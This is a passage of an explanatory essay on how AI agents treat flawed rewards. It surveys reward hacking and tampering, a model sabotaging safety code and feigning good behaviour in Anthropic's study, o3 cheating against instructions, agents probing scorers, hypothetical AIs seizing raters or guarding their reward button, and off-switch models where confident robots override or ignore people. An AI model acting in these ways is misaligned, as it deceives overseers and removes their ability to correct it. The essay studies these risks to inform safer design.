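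None of this shows that the agent will pursue the ratings. A model in which the chess teacher wants wins but misjudges sacrifices predicts her ratings perfectly, and it correctly represents what she wants. A network could use that model to predict her ratings and still play to win. So we also need to know which part of the model would guide the agent's actions.

### Why training might favour the ratings

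In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a written dialogue, Eli Tyre asks John Wentworth to explain item 20. Their example is an AI trained on human ratings of how happy people are. Wentworth expects the AI to have a roughly human concept of happiness, even without any labelled examples, because the concept is useful for understanding the world. But he expects that its planning will not aim at that concept.

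His reason is that training selects for reward. In the 1,000 chess positions, a learner that plays to win gets 950 approvals, and one that plays for approval gets 1,000. In each sacrifice position, training can strengthen the tendency to play for approval and weaken the tendency to play to win. Wentworth expects the AI to end up aiming at its own model of the rating process, even if it fully understands what the ratings were supposed to measure.

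Tyre objects that training would penalise the obvious abuses. An AI that seized its simulated raters and forced them to press the thumbs-up button would get a terrible score. Wentworth replies that the AI might learn the wrong lesson from the penalty. An AI with a good model of its training would predict that the real raters, who are watching the simulation, will mark it down for seizing the simulated ones. It would therefore leave them alone, and training would reinforce that reasoning. After deployment, the same reasoning would lead it to seize the real raters, because nobody would then be left to mark it down. For this to happen, the AI only has to predict its ratings accurately in both situations, without any long-term plan to deceive anyone.

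If the raters knew everything, the two aims would earn the same reward in training, and this pressure would disappear. But Wentworth points out that training would then not determine which aim the AI adopts, just as it did not for the CoinRun agent. The AI could still behave badly later, when the actions that earned high ratings were no longer the ones that made people happy.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that training would produce an AI that pursues ratings. In item 16 of his list, he denies that training on an exact objective makes a system adopt that objective, and cites the same evidence from evolution as Turner. In item 21, he adds that training can correct a false belief because it produces wrong predictions, but a goal that works well in training and differs from the intended one elsewhere produces no such error signal. So he expects knowledge to improve reliably as systems become more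 capable, but doesn't expect the same of goals. Wentworth notes that item 20 is about what happens if an AI optimises hard for ratings, not whether it will.

### How much error is too much

Tyre also asks why slightly wrong ratings should be so dangerous. Wentworth thinks small errors are harmless if they are small everywhere, which agrees with the limit that Everitt and colleagues' model puts on the harm from such errors. But he thinks human ratings are wildly wrong in many situations, including ordinary ones. Queues might take up 95 percent of a day at a theme park but only 30 percent of the memory of it. People also seem to underestimate how much a long commute will affect their happiness and overestimate the lasting effect of a serious injury. A reader of the dialogue suggests that most people, if asked how much we should spend to save one child from leukaemia, would say that no amount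 is too high, and that an AI that took this literally would spend everything on one child.

Wentworth gives three versions of what the AI's idea of "the rating process" might turn out to be, each with a different outcome:

- If it is what a person would think after seeing a few snapshots of the world, the AI arranges the places in the snapshots and does as it likes with the rest of the world.
- If it is the actual raters, the AI locks them into mechanical suits that press thumbs-up.
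- If it is the entry in the database, the AI takes over the software and fills the database with thumbs-up. Wentworth considers this the luckiest of the three.

Strong optimisation of an imperfect rating can still produce good outcomes. Another reader of the dialogue, who proved theorems about this with Drake Thomas, treats a rating as the sum of true value and error. Suppose a true value above 90 occurs once in a thousand outcomes, and an error above 90 occurs once in a million. If the two are independent, an outcome rated close to 100 is far more likely to be excellent than badly misjudged, so choosing the highest-rated outcomes yields high true value. If large errors are more common than large true values, the highest ratings mostly reflect errors.

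A third reader replies that true value and error are not independent in the cases that matter, and the theorems' author agrees that independence is the weakest assumption. For example, the behaviour that earned the boat in the lagoon the most points also kept it from finishing the race. An agent that can create errors, for instance by misleading a rater, also changes how common large errors are.

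### Testing where the reward comes from

The learner in Wentworth's argument learns the rating process from its training data. In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that an advanced agent would also run experiments to find out what produces its reward. Cohen explains their thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures, without error, how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

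Unlike the raters in item 20, nobody in this story misjudges anything, but the agent still has two explanations for its past rewards. Each reward may have been the number on the box or the number that reached the camera. These numbers have always been equal, so the agent can't tell from past experience which explanation is right.

The agent could find out whether the camera or the box determines its reward by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent has 1,000 steps left. If the camera determines its reward, the agent can get 1 instead of 0.6 on every remaining step, a total gain of 400. Assume that if the box determines its reward, the test wastes one step and the agent loses 0.6. An agent that gives the camera explanation a probability of 1 percent expects to gain 4 and lose about 0.6, so it runs the test. The test is worth running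 at any probability above about 0.15 percent.

The camera explanation is correct, so the test succeeds. The agent then has a reason to keep the paper in place and to stop anyone from removing it. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) had already reviewed arguments that such agents would seek unlimited power, including over people, to control their own reward. They also proposed a design meant to remove this incentive. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

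From the experiment, the agent learns which physical quantity sets the number it receives. It learns nothing about what the designers want, which is a better world whatever the camera sees. A reward maximiser would value the discovery, but a goal-inferring agent would regard the 1 on the paper as a false reading, like the house robot's reading in the shower, and would have no reason to leave the paper there. The argument therefore depends on the agent already being a reward maximiser, or on training making it one.

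### What an agent learns first

Tyre doubts that training would leave an agent with nothing but a model of the rating process. He suggests that early in training, the AI is not yet able to model its raters in detail. It first learns simpler things, such as that stabbing or shooting people is bad, and may generalise from these to a rule against violating anyone's body. By the time it understands the rating process, that rule may be part of what motivates it. It would then have a reason to keep the rule, and might go along with the raters' errors during training only to prevent further changes to its goals. Tyre admits that this scenario is bizarre.

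He also notes that his hope requires the AI to generalise by the right amount. If it generalises too little, it might learn not to stab people with pine-handled knives but still be willing to use birch-handled ones. If it generalises too far, it treats every rating as information about the raters and gives the rule against harming people no independent weight.

Wentworth replies that such rules resemble instincts, whereas general intelligence comes mostly from planning with a model of the world. People combine the two, and he thinks an AI trained for long enough would rely less on instincts than people do. Tyre counters that GPT-4 seemed fairly general, even though he guessed that it worked more like a pile of overlapping rules of thumb. He ends up accepting the argument about as much as he accepts any argument about superintelligence, and he expects reality to turn out strange in ways nobody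 predicted.

Turner rejects the premise that reward becomes the goal. *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. Turner expects few such agents because reward mostly strengthens computations about the task.

Turner then asks what a rubbish-collecting robot would do once it understood its reward button. The robot has learned to act so that rubbish ends up in the bin. It can predict that pressing the button would train it to press the button again, after which the rubbish would stay on the floor. Because it understands the rating process, it leaves the button alone. Turner compares this to people who avoid addictive drugs because they know their effects. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, adds that such a robot might still take control of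 the button to stop other people from changing its goals.

Turner and Cohen agree that AIXI would kill people and take control of its reward. AIXI is Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner, and by definition it chooses its actions to maximise expected reward. But Turner denies that we can learn much about trained networks from AIXI. He and Cohen disagree about whether more training makes a network more like it.

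Turner concedes that an agent trained on many different tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, might learn a habit of thinking about reward. Each task's own skills are strengthened only when the agent trains on that task, but thinking about reward could be useful in all of them, so every task might strengthen it. Turner adds that the rewarded activities themselves are reinforced just as strongly. The concession matters for current language models, but Turner says the essay doesn't analyse agents that start out as pretrained language models.

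### What reading human text changes

A language model is trained on text about chess before any teacher rates its moves. From that text it learns that people play to win, that beginners judge positions by counting pieces, and that a sacrifice can be brilliant. This gives it the kind of prior that the designer had to give the board-game learner. Burns and colleagues use the same kind of prior knowledge to explain why students can outperform weak teachers.

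But a prior about what people want is only knowledge, and it doesn't make an agent care whether they get it. Steven Byrnes (2025) makes this point in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a response to the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. He imagines someone with no social instincts who sees a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream. The observer learns what Ahmed wants and how to get it, but this gives them no reason to join the queue unless they already like ice cream. It also gives them no reason to care whether Ahmed gets some. A hunter can likewise understand very well what an animal wants without caring whether the animal gets it.

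Byrnes thinks language models are a partial exception because, for them, predicting human behaviour and producing it are the same operation. A model that learns which word people write next in a certain situation will write that word there itself. A model that has read a great deal by decent people therefore acquires some of their habits as well as knowledge of them. He regards a language model's apparent kindness as modest evidence that it is genuine.

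Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurements such as heart rate or exam results and adjusted according to user satisfaction. Such an agent would observe people without automatically copying them. Byrnes writes that if its task were to improve someone's fitness and its reward depended on a step counter, it could strap the counter to a paint shaker. It might do this while knowing that the user wanted to get fit.

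Byrnes applied the exception to models whose abilities came overwhelmingly from text. He noted that reinforcement learning was beginning to contribute more, and that a small but growing amount of callous behaviour had come with it. On his account, the protection should weaken as models learn more from rewards and less from people's writing.

These views lead to different predictions about an agent that understands its raters and gets the chance to control its own ratings:

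| View | What the agent mainly pursues | What it does with the chance |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | Its model of the rating process | Takes it, once no real rater can mark it down |
| Cohen | The reward it receives | Tests whether control works, then protects that control |
| Tyre | A mixture of ratings and simpler concepts that it learned early | May take it, but avoids some of the harms it learned to avoid |
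| Turner | Things that led to reward, such as tidying up | Leaves the ratings alone, or guards them to protect its goals |
| Byrnes, on models trained mostly on text | Whatever the people it learned from tend to pursue | Usually behaves as a decent person would |
| Byrnes, on agents trained mostly on reward | Its reward, or a learned estimate of it | Takes it when this pays |

### Knowing that a score is undeserved

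These predictions are hard to test because bad behaviour can come from ignorance as well as from indifference. A model that cheats on a test may not realise that its users would object. If it does know this, the cheating is stronger evidence about its goals.

One way to rule out ignorance is to tell the model. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* did this with five OpenAI and Anthropic models, released in 2024 and 2025, in four scenarios. Two adapted tests by Palisade Research, one on chess and one on whether a model lets itself be shut down. The third adapted a research engineering test from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the fourth was a more realistic version of the shutdown test.

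OpenAI's o3 reward hacked by far the most, followed by OpenAI's o1-preview and then Claude 3.7, while Claude 3.5 and Opus 4 did it least. This ranking calls for some caution, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a single prompt, judged what counted as reward hacking, and a version of that model was among the five tested. Still, o3 often reward hacked even when its instructions forbade it, which is hard to explain by ignorance.

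Such a model may not care more about its score than about its user, because language models also fail to act on what they know when they have nothing to gain. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave gpt-oss-20b a small maze described in text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read what the model represented internally. Before the model began its written reasoning, a probe could tell with 100 percent accuracy whether the model was holding the key, in situations the probe had not been trained on.

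The model still made bad moves. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, it walked into a wall, although it correctly reported that the way was blocked when they asked it separately. When they stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move, its preferred move was one of the best available 76.7 percent of the time.

To measure the problem, they inferred from the model's moves how much it valued each situation, then calculated how much less value each move had than the best move, given what the model seemed to believe. The average loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards. The model's representation of its own location became less precise during reasoning, so the improvement didn't come from a clearer picture of the maze. The inferred values are rough. They predicted only 45.2 percent of the model's moves in unfamiliar situations after reasoning,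 compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing among the four directions.

Hitting the wall was clearly not this model's goal. Similarly, a model that outputs a statement that its user would disapprove of an exploit, and then uses the exploit anyway, may have failed to apply that information when selecting its action. But such lapses should lower the score at least as often as they raise it, so if a model disregards its instructions mainly when doing so raises its score, the score is probably influencing its choices.

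Knowing about a reward can also lead an agent to avoid it, as people sometimes do. Byrnes describes the human brain as a reinforcement learner whose built-in reward favours an addictive drug, while its learned estimate of what is good for it favours staying away. People often act on the learned estimate. Some people with an alcohol problem take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which changes their own reward to match their judgement. This supports Turner's claim that an agent can understand its reward and decline to pursue it. But Byrnes also warns that a programmer who had written that reward function would have lost control of what the agent pursued.

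### Cheating in production training

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) examines what a model learns from a reward that it can cheat. Researchers at Anthropic gave a pretrained language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making the program exit early so that the tests appear to pass. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones they knew were open to such tricks.

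The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts. Half of its answers about its goals involved reasoning about how to appear better behaved than it was. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in conversations, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

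Neither "do the task" nor "get a high score" explains this very well. Sabotaging a piece of safety research earned the model nothing in training. The researchers suggest that the model had already learned from human text to associate cheating with other kinds of bad conduct, so training it to cheat strengthened those too. If so, learning from human text doesn't always favour the designers' intentions, because a model learns from it what someone who cheats on a test might do next as well as what decent people do.

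The researchers made cheating easier to discover by supplying the documents and selecting vulnerable tasks. The results show that this chain of effects can happen with realistic training tasks, but they give little indication of how often it happens when nobody sets it up.

### Changing the lesson without changing the reward

In the same study, the researchers tried a remedy called inoculation prompting. They left the flawed tests in place and added a line to the model's training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated in more than 99 percent of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent compared with training without the line.

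Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) show the principle in a simpler case in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instructions said that the model always speaks Spanish, it learned to write in capitals but still answered in English when the instruction was absent. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to make it a general habit.

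A model that cheats with its users' permission is following instructions, while one that cheats against their wishes is practising disobedience. The resulting models differ a great deal, even though the rewards and the rewarded behaviour are nearly identical. This is hard to reconcile with the view that ratings alone determine what a model comes to pursue, and it fits Turner's claim that a reward's effect depends on the computations that led to it. However, the cheating rate supports Wentworth, since the models learned to exploit the gap between the tests and the task almost every time.

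Inoculation prompting doesn't help a model discover the true goal. In the board game, it would be like telling the learner to play for the teacher's approval in these lessons. The learner might then treat captures in sacrifice positions as part of the lesson and more readily drop the habit when someone asks it to win. But it still wouldn't have learned from the teacher which sacrifices work, and the designers would have to know beforehand that her ratings could be exploited in this way.

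### Agents that investigate the scorer

Recent agents have also examined how their scores are produced, as Cohen and his colleagues predicted. Some agents in Wen and colleagues' project used their scores to extract the test labels. In August 2026, METR reported that when AI agents attacked an outside company during a security evaluation, they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

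Both cases resemble the example of the piece of paper in front of the camera, because the agents acted on the world to find out what determined their score. They fit Wentworth's prediction better than the idea of a robot that thinks only about rubbish. But a goal-inferring agent might also study the scorer if its instructions leave the task unclear, because the scorer is good evidence of what the designers want.

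The two kinds of agent differ in how they use the information. An agent trying to learn the goal would have no reason to use a trick that raised its score without serving that goal, and could report the flaw to its designers. Some of Wen and colleagues' agents submitted the labels they had extracted, as a reward maximiser would. But this doesn't establish that they pursued the score for its own sake. Their assignment was to raise it, so they may have been following their instructions too literally.

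## What the agent should do while the goal is uncertain

An agent that pursues the true goal may have to act while it is still unsure what that goal is. It can plan for the worst case, like the robot that went around the lava. Everitt and colleagues studied another option, quantilisation, for agents that can't get decoupled feedback. A quantilising agent doesn't maximise its observed reward.

### Choosing at random among good options

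In the simplest form of quantilisation, the agent visits every state and lists those whose observed reward reaches a threshold. It then picks one of them at random and stays there.

Suppose there are 100 rooms, at most one of them corrupt, and the threshold is 0.9. Everitt and colleagues assume that good states are common, so at least ten rooms meet the threshold. At worst, one of the ten has a false reading and a true reward of 0, while the other nine each have a true reward of at least 0.9. The agent's average true reward is then at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 per step. No policy can average more than 1 per step, so the agent's regret is at most 0.19 per step.

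With q corrupt states out of n, the best threshold is 1 − √(q/n), and the bound is

average regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

Moving the threshold in either direction weakens this guarantee. At 0.98, perhaps only two rooms qualify and one of them is corrupt, so the guarantee is only 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49. At 0.5, fifty rooms qualify and only one is corrupt, but the other 49 may be worth only 0.5 each, so the guarantee is again 0.49.

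With two corrupt rooms in a hundred, the bound is about 0.26, while the reward maximiser and the goal-inferring agent can each lose 0.99 per step.

Choosing at random helps because an agent that always prefers one reading can end up in the room where that reading is false. But the agent has to choose at random among rooms rather than actions. Suppose one action leads to a good room with an accurate reading of 0.99, and 99 actions lead to the same corrupt room, where the reading is a false 1. An agent that sometimes tries a random action will still spend nearly all its time in the corrupt room. A quantiliser chooses at random between the two rooms, so it has an even chance of picking the good one.

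Everitt and colleagues tested quantilisation on the small grid where Q-learning had settled on the corrupt tile, which was really worth 0, instead of a good tile worth 0.9. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps:

| Good tiles | Q-learning | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
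| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

An agent equally likely to choose the corrupt tile or any of the good ones would average 0.45 with one good tile, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The results roughly match these averages for two and four good tiles. With one good tile, the agent did much worse than this at the two higher thresholds. Individual runs also varied widely, because an agent that picks the corrupt tile tends to stay there.

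The method fails when good options don't greatly outnumber corrupt ones. It is also harder to apply when the agent can't keep earning reward by staying in one state, as in most real tasks. The agent then has to choose among policies, and many policies with high observed reward may get that reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues define a general version that chooses among policies that earn their reward in different states. Its guarantee is often weak, and they say the algorithm is unsuitable for practical use.

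They speculate that quantilisation would work well in the boat race. Circling scored only about 20 percent more than racing, so an agent could give up that 20 percent and choose among many ways of winning. But a boat can also circle in many slightly different ways, so the agent would need to recognise these as variations on one trick.

Quantilisation protects an agent from options with inflated ratings, but it doesn't help the agent find good options with low ratings. In the board game, the teacher disapproves of winning sacrifices, so those moves never reach the threshold.

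### Letting a person stop the agent

An uncertain agent can also let someone else make the final decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot would have a reason to do this. The robot is considering an action and wants what is best for a person, but it isn't sure how much the action is worth to her. It can go ahead without giving her a chance to intervene, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it continue or switch it off.

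Suppose a house robot is about to throw away a pile of papers. It thinks there is an 80 percent chance that they are rubbish, in which case clearing them is worth 10. Otherwise she needs them, and throwing them away is worth −20. Its three choices have these expected values:

- Going ahead is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, if she stops the robot exactly when she needs the papers.

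The robot gains 4 by waiting, because her decision gives it information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

The proof assumes that the person's choice depends on the value of the action. If the robot were switched off at random, as in a power cut, either going ahead or switching itself off would always be at least as good as waiting. A robot therefore has to treat a press of the switch as evidence about its goal.

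### What happens when the agent is confident

If the robot becomes 99 percent sure that the papers are rubbish, going ahead is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9. The gain from waiting falls from 4 to 0.2, and at complete certainty it is zero.

Real people also make mistakes, so waiting for a person's decision can be worse than going ahead without it. Suppose the person decides wrongly 10 percent of the time. At 80 percent confidence, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 20 = 6.8, while going ahead is worth 4. At 99 percent confidence, waiting is worth 8.9 and going ahead is worth 9.7, so the robot goes ahead. With these numbers, it stops deferring once it is about 95 percent sure.

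An agent is sometimes right to ignore a person who tries to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. The danger comes from misplaced confidence. In the first board-game example, a learner with a poor error model became almost 99 percent sure of the wrong goal after two approvals. A robot with that much confidence would ignore the person when she had good reason to stop it.

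Yudkowsky calls a general form of this objection the problem of fully updated deference. Once an agent has learned everything it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them. If a wrong prior or error model has led it to wrong conclusions, its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to let people correct it.

Later work on the game also focuses on people who aren't fully rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game in standard game theory and notes that the robot can't always trust the person to be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates a person's preferences from what she communicates. The paper proves that if her rationality is limited, the robot will leave its switch working only if it is uncertain about her preferences. But uncertainty may not be enough, since the robot that was 99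 percent sure still bypassed the person. The paper assumes that both sides know the robot's prior, and it leaves repeated interactions for future work.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that repeatedly receives orders from a person and decides whether to follow them. They prove that if the person sometimes gives poor orders, a robot that infers her preferences can do better than one that always obeys. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best. The less rational she is, the more the robot eventually gains, although it also learns more slowly.

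We would want the board-game learner to do the same and ignore its teacher's advice on sacrifices once it knows what she is trying to achieve. But the proof assumes that the robot has the right model of the human. Milli and colleagues found that a robot disobeys too often if its model leaves out something the human cares about.

Suppose the robot describes options by two features, and three options score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The person orders the robot to take the middle one. No weights on these features make the middle option better than both of the others, so the robot will never choose it. She may have a good reason, such as a fire risk in the other two options, but the robot can't represent that reason and treats her order as a mistake.

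Milli and colleagues use such cases as a warning sign. They consider a robot that acts on whichever goal makes the person's orders most probable. With a good model, it should nearly always obey her first order. If it is inclined to disobey that order, its model is probably missing a feature, and it should become more obedient. They also found that adding irrelevant features to the model makes a robot more obedient, so they recommend a model that is too complex over one that is too simple.

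Another advantage of this kind of robot is that it acts the same way even if it misjudges how often the person slips. That doesn't protect it against a consistent bias, such as counting pieces.

### Agents that influence what they learn

An agent that learns about its goal while acting can affect the evidence it receives. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to aim for and adopts the answer. The reward is 10 if the child's goal is to be a banker and 1 if it is to be a doctor, which is harder to achieve. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". A child who wants the highest reward will ask the mother and learn nothing from her answer.

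Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of actions can change which reward function it ends up with on average. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts that the agent can't control. For instance, if a child's parents are certain to agree, the child can find out what they think by asking either one, but can't affect the answer.

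An agent with a riggable process may accept an outcome that is worse under every reward function it is considering. If asking the mother carries a one-point penalty, the child gets 10 − 1 = 9 by asking her and only 1 by asking the father. The child therefore asks the mother, even though asking her scores one point lower than asking the father under either career's reward function.

Such an agent can also avoid learning its true goal. In one experiment, the agent could ask its parents which career to pursue, collect money or fetch a stethoscope. Both parents would have said "doctor", but until it asked, the agent gave equal weight to banker and doctor. The money was worth 10 to a banker and each step cost 0.1, so the agent expected a reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 for going straight to the money. Asking would have committed it to the doctor's goal and a much smaller reward. It took the money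 without asking, and its true reward was −0.1.

A process can be unriggable and still be open to manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play chess as white or black, and the agent's goal will be for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals without swapping the sides, so that it will want its opponent to win. White and black are each still 50 percent likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

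Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened without the agent's influence. They illustrate it with instructions in an envelope:

- "Maximise the reward that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago" is uninfluenceable, because the agent can't change the past.
- "Maximise the reward that will be in this envelope in an hour" is riggable, because the agent can write the message itself.
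- "Maximise the reward that would have been in this envelope in an hour if we had never turned you on" is uninfluenceable again. The agent can still write a message, but doing so tells it nothing about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

In the experiment, an agent of this kind took the mother's answer as the correct goal and could predict it without asking her. It went straight for the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

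This protection makes later corrections harder. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

### Removing the reason to tamper

An agent may also be able to change the program that calculates its reward, or the corrections people make to that program. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) compares remedies using causal diagrams. An agent can have a reason to alter something only if a chain of arrows runs from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive to tamper, but can't prove that one exists.

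Their example is a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the reward program mistakenly rewards rocks. The user will correct it if the agent walks past, and the agent can also change the settings itself by stepping on certain tiles. Different designs behave as follows:

| Design | How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | By the reward it will actually receive | Changes the settings to reward both, then collects both |
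| Current reward, expecting changes | By its present reward program, knowing that the program may change | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current reward, ignoring changes | By its present reward program, as if that program will always control it | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
| Direct learning | By the user's intention, which it treats as an unknown fact | Visits the user to learn the goal, then collects diamonds |
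| Counterfactual reward | By the program the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a safe policy | Collects diamonds |

Direct learning resembles the goal-inferring agent, and its success depends on its error model, which describes how the user's corrections relate to the intended reward. The designer has to specify this model because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't check the model against data. If the designer gets it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Everitt and colleagues cite Ryan Carey's 2018 work on this danger. The same danger weakens the case for deference in the off-switch game.

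The counterfactual design avoids that problem if the agent can learn how the user makes corrections. But it may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy. Both designs also give the agent a reason to seek more information about the user's wishes, possibly by unpleasant means such as forceful interrogation.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining two of the approaches, so that the agent would learn about the goal in an uninfluenceable way but plan as if nobody were going to change the learning process. It would then have no reason to stop the user from changing that process or switching it off. This partly answers the worry that an uninfluenceable agent is hard to correct.

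An agent could also feed the reward program false information without changing the program itself. In another version of the grid, the agent can put pictures of diamonds in front of its own camera. One remedy is to base the reward on where the agent believes the diamonds are instead of on what the camera shows. An agent that knows it put up the pictures doesn't believe the pictured diamonds are real, so it gains no reward from them. This requires the reward program to read the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent may find beliefs that the program misinterprets.

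Jonathan Uesato and colleagues (2020) proposed a different method, called decoupled approval. The agent carries out one action and asks a supervisor to rate another, which it chooses independently. Suppose the agent does its work 90 percent of the time and hacks its approval display the other 10 percent. The supervisor's honest approval is 0.8 for work and 0 for the hack, but during a hack the display shows 1 whichever action the agent asked about.

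With ordinary feedback, the hack gets 1 and work gets 0.8, so training favours the hack. With decoupled approval, work gets an average of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82 and the hack gets 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so training favours work. This calculation assumes a hack inflates the approval of every action equally and that its effects don't last.

None of these methods corrects a supervisor's honest mistakes. A chess teacher who judges positions by counting pieces would still approve of captures, even if the learner could not tamper with her ratings. Everitt and colleagues say that their designs leave open how to specify a good reward.

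### When the person's goal changes

The methods so far assume that the person has a fixed goal. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers people whose preferences change, partly because of the AI system.

In their example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown the theories at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates being shown them at +100. If the system shows him the theories at ten successive steps, and Bob rates each step at the time, the ratings add up to −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. If doing nothing is worth 0, a system that maximised the total would therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

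This problem differs from the chess teacher's bias, because Bob's ratings may report exactly what he wants each time. Better statistics won't tell the system which version of Bob to listen to, and each obvious rule has drawbacks:

- **His preferences at the start.** The system leaves Bob alone if he begins as a sceptic. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one and pulls him back if he starts to change his mind.
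- **His preferences at the end.** The system has a reason to convert him even if it has only one step in which to act.
- **The preferences he would have developed without the system.** This resembles the counterfactual methods above. But it gives up on helping people develop better preferences than they would have formed alone, which may be the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

A system that serves a person's starting preferences may also change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would dislike the life. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

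A more cautious rule is to act only when every version of the person would prefer the result to doing nothing. In Bob's case, this leaves the system nothing to do. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules in all and found that each either encourages undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be practical.

We can't tell from the numbers alone which rule is right. A person with the same ratings as Bob might hate exercise at first and value it later, and many people would welcome being influenced in this way. Carroll and colleagues conclude that choosing whose preferences count requires a moral judgement.

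This choice is already implicit in current systems. The usual way of training language models from human feedback resembles the rule that uses final preferences, because raters judge a response after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone may have affected their judgement. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of how to treat changing preferences.
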